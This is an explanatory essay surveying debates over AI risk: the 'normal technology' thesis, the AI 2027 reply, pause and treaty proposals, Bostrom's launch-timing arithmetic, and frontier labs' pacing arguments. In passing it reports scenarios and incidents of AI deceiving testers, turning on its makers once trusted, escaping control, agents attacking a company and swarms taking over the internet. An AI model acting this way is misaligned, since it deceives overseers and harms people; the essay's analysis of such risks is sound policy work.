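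Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Building the applications can be slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it needed only hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely let the cars learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it one firm at a time.

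"AI as Normal Technology" argues that headline figures on AI use can mislead. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study it cites estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At either end of that range, an hour of using AI yields about fifteen minutes of extra work.

Test scores mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90% of people who sat the bar exam, but little of a lawyer's work resembles answering exam questions. The most important legal tasks, such as deciding how to argue a case, are hard to turn into a benchmark because they have no answer key.

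### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people using AI.

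Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For humans to lose control, capable systems would have to acquire power and then use it against human interests. Alignment research mostly tries to prevent the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first, by auditing and monitoring AI systems and limiting what those systems can access.

Redefining the term can't settle the matter, though, because the argument still depends on a prediction that few real-world tasks resemble chess. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, so "people using AI" have little advantage there over AI alone. They expect trained humans to stay roughly level with AI at two tasks they think are unlike chess, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

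### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same outlook to policy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which compares nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands) with resilience (being able to withstand harm and recover from it). Nuclear nonproliferation has worked as well as it has because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government trying to keep capabilities scarce would have to require licenses for more and more models, and a single discovery that made training cheap could still defeat the effort.

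Resilience relies on defences outside the AI model. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking dangerous substances, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

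Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption protects jobs but weakens security, because a criminal can try a new model immediately while a hospital may need years to replace its software. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts their account of the economy but rejects their account of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience depends on legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, areas where the US government has a poor record. This is a serious weakness in their plan, but restrictions partly share it, because a few months' delay helps only if somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

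### Outside both camps

The essay rejects utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years are in the same quadrant as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in a third quadrant, where people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, they agree that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, and ask how to make trials faster.

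The chart favors the view of the people who drew it, since it shows every other group as overlooking something. But it separates how fast AI capabilities advance from how fast AI is adopted, which a single scale from optimist to pessimist cannot do. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) likewise lists "normal" technology as a third view, alongside the views that AI is hype and that it may lead to superintelligence.

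People often mistake the position for a low opinion of AI, perhaps because Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written a bestseller called *AI Snake Oil*. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange, since the thesis doesn't depend on models being weak. The position is also compatible with putting present harms first. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or job losses.

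### The reply from AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month as the essay, describes a future in which companies automate AI research and soon reach superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one ending, which Pinker quotes, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

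The AI Futures Project first disputes the claim that adoption will be slow. The essay had pointed to cautious institutions such as hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. The project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. This shows how fast individuals can adopt a tool. But factories gained from electricity only after their owners reorganised them, and doctors can check treatment plans with a chatbot without any such change to their hospitals.

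The AI Futures Project's better argument is that a few users may be enough to produce extremely capable AI. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use it for research. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, these companies could develop such systems while most hospitals are still running old software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that smooth, exponential growth can still be very fast.

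The two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently present methods learn from data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The group also sees no reason why AI should stop at human level in forecasting. Researchers have found ordinary people who forecast better than professional pundits, and then ways of combining forecasts that do better still, though an observer in 1980 might have thought the pundits were the limit.

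The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they reject policies built on numerical estimates of it. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The comparison is persuasive against doing nothing until the uncertainty is gone, but less so against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research into the risk and build defences that would be useful whether or not it is real.

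### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk magazine with Kokotajlo, two other *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. At a workshop, the group had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and was surprised to find none.

Most of the text depends on its definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They think AI could master most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

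They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Both groups would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check the models, and strengthen protection for whistleblowers. They think governments need enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing, and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic. They consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good.

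| Remaining disagreement | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon, and not from laboratory work alone | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What will happen when AI automates AI research? | Lack of real-world data and other outside limits will still hold it back | Progress will accelerate dramatically |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can replace workers | In some cases, how close AI is to automating AI research |
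| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Other controls will help manage it | Only while AI is fairly weak |

The second row is the crux. The joint text quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

### The evidence of 2026

Both groups signed a forecast that in early 2029 AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years before that date.

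The proofs weaken the essay's suggestion that research habits and computing costs would slow progress in methods, and its claim that AI can far surpass people at only a few intellectual tasks. But they fit its account of where AI improves fastest. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, as AlphaZero could. Open-ended research lacks such a check. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

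Another shared expectation was that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, complained that Google had released neither the code nor the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines. But they agreed that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost autonomously for very long periods on certain tasks.

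The prediction about persuasion also looks shaky. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't plainly against the donor's interests, so these findings don't refute the exact prediction. But they cast doubt on the idea behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasiveness.

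The economy has behaved much more as the essay expected. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to double. One year's figure can't isolate AI's effect, but it counts against forecasts of an immediate economic transformation. Lee Vinsel (2026), the scholar who coined "criti-hype", thinks people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

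Slow productivity growth doesn't favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view over that of *AI 2027*, which also predicts a normal economy until strong AGI is close. Evidence on automated AI research would better distinguish the two views.

Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

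Stable headcounts support the view that AI will not suddenly make workers unnecessary. If AI did cause the gap among young people, though, it affected one part of the labour market within about four years of ChatGPT's release. The essay allows for different speeds in different sectors and mentions heavy job losses among copywriters and translators. Its argument is less helpful for graduates who can't get a first job, because people usually learn to supervise work by doing it.

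### Safety as ordinary engineering

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan reject extinction scenarios more flatly, while treating safety as a normal part of building things. Pinker's November 2026 essay came after Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

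In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to conquer, and that engineers develop technologies step by step and test them before putting them in charge of anything. He also argued that an AI smart enough to overpower humanity would be too smart to wreck the world by misunderstanding an order. But a system can understand an order without having any motive to obey it. Ordinary testing also works badly on a system that behaves well because it is being tested, and the AI in *AI 2027* waits to turn on its makers until they believe they have solved alignment.

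Kaplan, who earned his doctorate in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, spoke to Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He compared chatbots to dogs that can bark but not bite. He takes agents more seriously, and wants attention on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

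Kaplan dismisses a different story from the one in *AI 2027*, where the AI kills people because they are in its way, which requires neither consciousness nor a grievance. His remedies suit a world where failures stay small enough to repair. Product liability, for instance, makes a company pay after its product hurts somebody, so it requires a court, a solvent company and a surviving plaintiff.

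## Slowing down now in order to build later

People who think humanity might not recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure want the safety work finished before anyone builds one. Many of them expect AI to bring great benefits but want it later. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 described "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had while society adapted. Journalists usually count the letter's supporters as pessimists, although people can want a delay and still be hopeful about the technology.

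### What people mean by a pause

People use the word "pause" for at least four proposals: a halt of fixed length, a halt until certain conditions are met, a limit on general-purpose systems that exempts narrow tools, and a permanent ban.

The best-known proposal for a fixed-length halt is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. Other AI work could continue. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks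 manageable, a condition that, read strictly, sets no end date.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that halts the training of systems beyond GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. By February 2025, three international AI summits had produced no binding agreement, so PauseAI (2025) asked for a faster process that includes the United States and China and that no single country can veto. PauseAI calls the pause "temporary" in the 2025 proposal, but says in both proposals that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems.

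The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* sets a condition for starting the pause instead. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, companies pause only if AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants to limit general systems and keep narrow ones. In *Stop!* (2026), he begs companies not to create AI that rapidly improves itself without clear evidence that it is safe. He would redirect the resources to specialised models, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This kind of limit specifies only which systems to halt, so it can be combined with any end date. PauseAI also exempts narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

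The boundary is hard to draw. PauseAI's 2025 text counts a model as general if it has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Many models have passed 86% since then, so a threshold meant for frontier models would now cover quite ordinary ones.

Permanent bans have few supporters. Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may not want one. Their website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. The ban in Sanders and Casar's bill,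 by contrast, would be permanent.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

No leading laboratory paused in 2023. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, among them Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. That is plausible, though ChatGPT, released less than four months before the letter, would have alarmed people anyway. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", by legislators.

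On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives some idea of how mixed the signatories were. The fuller list in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, includes Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI and several evangelical leaders. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000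 signatures.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because the prohibition is "not lifted before" the conditions hold, with no promise to lift it afterwards. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". A breakthrough in alignment would not obviously resolve either of Moore's objections.

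The institute did not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. This makes signatures easier to collect, but a treaty would have to settle both points. Jon Wolfsthal, a signatory who had worked at the US National Security Council, objected to describing the discussion as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

### The cost and benefit of waiting a year

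Whether to delay superintelligence by a year depends on how much safer the delay would make it and what people would lose in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so most of the deaths during each year of delay might be avoidable.

Let *N* be the number of people alive and *D* the number who die during the year but whom such an AI would have saved. Let *p* be the chance that launching it now kills everyone, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work lowers that chance. Counting only people alive today, waiting saves lives if

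(*N* − *D*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > *N*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the expected number of survivors if the launch comes in a year, and the right side is the number if it comes now. *N* is 8.2 billion and *D* is 62 million, which generously assumes that the AI would have prevented every death that year. The other numbers are illustrative. If *p* is 10%, waiting breaks even when the year of safety work lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

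To include future generations as well, we can assume that a good outcome leads to 100 million births a year for 10,000 years, or a trillion people, and that waiting means losing one of those years.

| Who counts | Risk after waiting | Expected lives, launch now | Expected lives, launch in a year | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 9.5% | 7.380 billion | 7.365 billion | −15 million |
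| People alive now | 9% | 7.380 billion | 7.406 billion | +26 million |
| Future people as well | 9.5% | 907.4 billion | 912.3 billion | +4.9 billion |

A half-point gain in safety is too small to justify the wait if only living people count, but it is worth almost five billion lives if future people count too. The gain needed to justify waiting then falls from 0.7 points to about 0.015. With these numbers, waiting is justified as long as a future person counts for at least about a three-hundredth as much as a living one.

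In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space quickly. By his most conservative estimate, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He noted that the answer changes for people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway, because they have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

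His 2026 paper compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the years of life it could give people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately is then better for them than never launching if the risk that it kills them is below 97%, since 1,400 × (1 − risk) is then greater than 40. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

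Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's answers become more cautious when people can wait while safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. If that share is a tenth, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once when the risk starts at 5%, waiting eight months when it starts at 20%, and waiting more than nine years when it starts at 50%. By his formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Other assumptions can change the advice. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year, the paper recommends launching immediately, but if people also discount the future at 3% a year, it recommends waiting 29 years.

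The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day equals about 0.76% a year, and the rate for people now alive will rise only as they age. The model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as it should in the first year of waiting. Using the real rate in the same condition lowers the risk at which to launch in the near term from about 19% to about 6%.

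Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have an actual AGI to test, so a month of safety work then would achieve more than a month now. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry towards AGI and then be ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. A supporter of the 2023 letter could accept his risk calculations and still reject his advice to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who signed that letter, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and its position "abhorrent".

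In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader complained that the choice of ethical view decides the answer in advance. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out other things living people want, such as a good future for their children. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thought its implications were worth working out. The first complaint is fair, since the first and last rows of the table give opposite answers for the same half-point gain in safety, but it applies equally to *Astronomical Waste*.

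Even someone who gives future generations full weight should not wait indefinitely, because nuclear war or engineered pandemics could end humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by a larger proportion than the other dangers lower it. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year of work that makes a good outcome half a percentage point more likely is still well worth the wait. The wait should end once a year's work adds less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

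All these calculations assume that a delay makes AI safer. If a badly designed pause instead raised the risk by half a percentage point, the calculation that counts future generations would show a loss of about five billion lives rather than a gain of about that size. Giving more weight to future generations therefore makes it more important to design a pause well.

### Would a pause work?

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but argued that if one company stopped alone, it would fall behind and the world would get the same technology slightly later from people who were less worried about it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the present situation to driving a car with no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the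 company as saying that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Fudan University's analysis adds that both the United States and China would have to take part.

PauseAI accepts that no country will give up its advantage for long if others don't, though it thinks the United States should start a pause alone because nearly all the leading companies are there. A leader can pause without falling behind for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so the leader would have to choose carefully when to pause.

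The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts that even an international agreement would survive, since every state would have a strong incentive to cheat. The strength of that incentive depends on how dangerous governments believe AI is. Suppose, on the scale where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points, that a secret AI programme would give a government an advantage worth 10. Its own people would die in a catastrophe too, so it gains by cheating if it thinks the programme adds 5 percentage points of extinction risk, but loses if it thinks the programme adds 20. Even in the second case, it may cheat if it suspects that a rival has already started, since by holding back it would face most of the risk anyway and also fall behind. Governments that fear AI could therefore keep a treaty if they could check on each other, but those that don't fear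 it would have little reason to join.

Some AI and world leaders have started to sound more willing to slow AI development. In September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Later that month world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in his *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this but said practical solutions were needed.

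One practical problem is inspection. The most powerful models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a highly centralised supply chain. PauseAI proposes tracking the chips, monitoring electricity use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, cites arms control treaties as precedents in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. The Internet Governance Project once tried to help set up a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks. In its experience, the technical side is easier than getting rival states to commit to an institution that could deprive them of an advantage.

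Inspection would also get harder every year. If better methods halved the computing needed to train a given model each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 10²² after ten years. PauseAI expects that people may eventually be able to train dangerous models on consumer hardware, and it suggests considering limits on the publication of training algorithms and on improvements to chips. Such limits would be severe, and they come close to the worldwide surveillance of computing that the Internet Governance Project warns an effective pause would require. Tracking chips might support a pause of several years, but it would be poorly suited to an indefinite one.

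Faster chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. If chips of a given price double in speed every two years, a company that resumes training after ten years will have chips 32 times as fast. It could skip several generations of models, and nobody could learn from the weaker ones in between. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* replies that such a jump is unlikely, that the pause should also cover relevant improvements in computing, and that nobody should resume anyway without knowing how to build safe AI. The last reply works only if the pause ends by choice. If a large country leaves the pause, its companies will use the faster chips regardless of what safety researchers have learned by then. Governments could make a planned ending less abrupt by raising the limit on training in small steps.

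A pause could also slow safety research, because researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by working with advanced systems. For this reason, PauseAI would let a regulator approve certain training runs. Bostrom's point about timing is harder to answer. If researchers learn most after AGI exists, a pause long before then would achieve little, and people who see no benefit from it may refuse to pause again when it would help more. A six-month halt in 2023 could have had that effect, since it would have given researchers extra time with models that now look primitive. But waiting for the perfect moment requires somebody to recognise it, and companies would be under the greatest pressure to deploy just when Bostrom wants them to stop.

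Another danger is that a temporary limit never ends. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Every year, waiting one more year seems sensible. The 2023 letter mentions human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as technologies that society has paused. Restrictions on human cloning have lasted for decades, while the US government's moratorium on funding some gain-of-function experiments lasted from 2014 to 2017.

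Critics of a pause often warn both that countries will cheat and that the pause will become permanent. Either could happen, but both are unlikely to happen to the same treaty, because if several countries are secretly building advanced AI, the treaty is not keeping the technology from humanity for ever. Conversely, Bostrom argues that tighter global enforcement makes a ban more likely to become permanent, because it leaves no country where development could continue.

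Governments could guard against drift by giving a treaty an expiry date, so they would have to agree again to extend it. But that would allow training to resume on schedule even if nobody had solved alignment. Bostrom uses his models to suggest instead launching a system when it keeps passing safety tests and waiting when it fails. The tests he imagines can identify a "clearly terrible" system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one.

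## Building frontier AI while warning about it

Most of the people who would have to decide when a system is safe enough to launch run companies, and several of them describe the danger much as campaigners for a pause do. Swenson (2026) recalls in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He runs Anthropic anyway, and thinks that doing so makes the bad outcome less likely.

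### The argument for being at the frontier

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, or escaping its makers' control, depend on how they train it, test it and hold it back. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models, because rivals would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

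In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also value competition between companies because they think it helps prevent concentration of power. Amodei worries more that competition makes companies cut corners.

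Put together, the case for building at the frontier needs seven premises.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever one careful company does | Empirical | An agreement to stop that governments can enforce |
| The way developers build it makes a large difference to the risk | Empirical | Signs that alignment fails under every known method |
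| The careful company is more careful than whoever would take its place | Empirical | Promises it drops once they become expensive |
| Safety research needs the strongest models | Empirical | Major results from older or smaller models |
| A leading company can improve its rivals' conduct and the law | Empirical | Rivals who copy its products but not its precautions |
| These gains outweigh the speed the company adds to the race | Empirical | Signs that its entry brought dangerous systems much closer |
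| People may impose a risk on others without their consent if this lowers the total risk | Moral | No measurement could settle it |

If five companies are able to build superintelligence, each may be right that another will build it if it doesn't. That gives each company a reason to join the race, but no reason to refuse a deal that binds all five, because under that deal none of them would build it.

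The case for building frontier AI while warning about it depends heavily on the claim that careful development makes a large difference. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good management would be enough for a superintelligence. If he is right, careful development would still lead to the same disaster.

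Amodei makes a good case that safety research needs strong models. Studying alignment on the models of 2023, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since those models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. But researchers can have the access they need without owning the company that makes the model. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. If this became common, researchers could study the strongest models without helping to build any, though only for as long as the builders allowed it.

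There is some evidence that a leader can influence its rivals. A TIME profile of Amodei describes Anthropic as the first laboratory to commit to matching its safeguards to the risks of new models before training them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. When Amodei announced the outside evaluators, Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. A rich company can afford these precautions, but it's less clear that anyone would copy one that meant losing the lead.

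### Promises with a trigger

Under policies of this sort, the developer makes a conditional commitment: if a model reaches a named capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further, or halt. People can support such a promise without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous, because it protects those who expect the capability next year and requires those who never expect it to give up almost nothing.

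In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards and meet a critical cybersecurity threshold, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). This is roughly how a conditional commitment should work, since the company delayed a launch because of what its model could do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits on training that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. That milestone could be, for example, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The limits would rest on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on other measurements. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says he expects further transformative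 capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.7.

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic cuts words into more of them than OpenAI does, which makes each one easier to predict. If two equally good models read the same 1,000 words and each accumulates 910 units of prediction error, the one that divides the text into 1,300 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,700 scores 0.54. Only the second would seem to be far past the limit. Developers could avoid this by measuring error per character of an agreed text, so the objection looks like a reason to repair the proposal rather than drop it.

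### What the leaders would accept

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back. By September he had changed his mind, both because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly by increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, now that there are models worth studying, could greatly reduce the danger.

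He supports slower progress but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan for pacing has three levels, each with a different condition. Anthropic accepts outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. Limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and governments would have to help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A global arrangement would need ways to check that China was complying, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls in the meantime.

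He also ranks possible international agreements by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. For the speed limit, he cites Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

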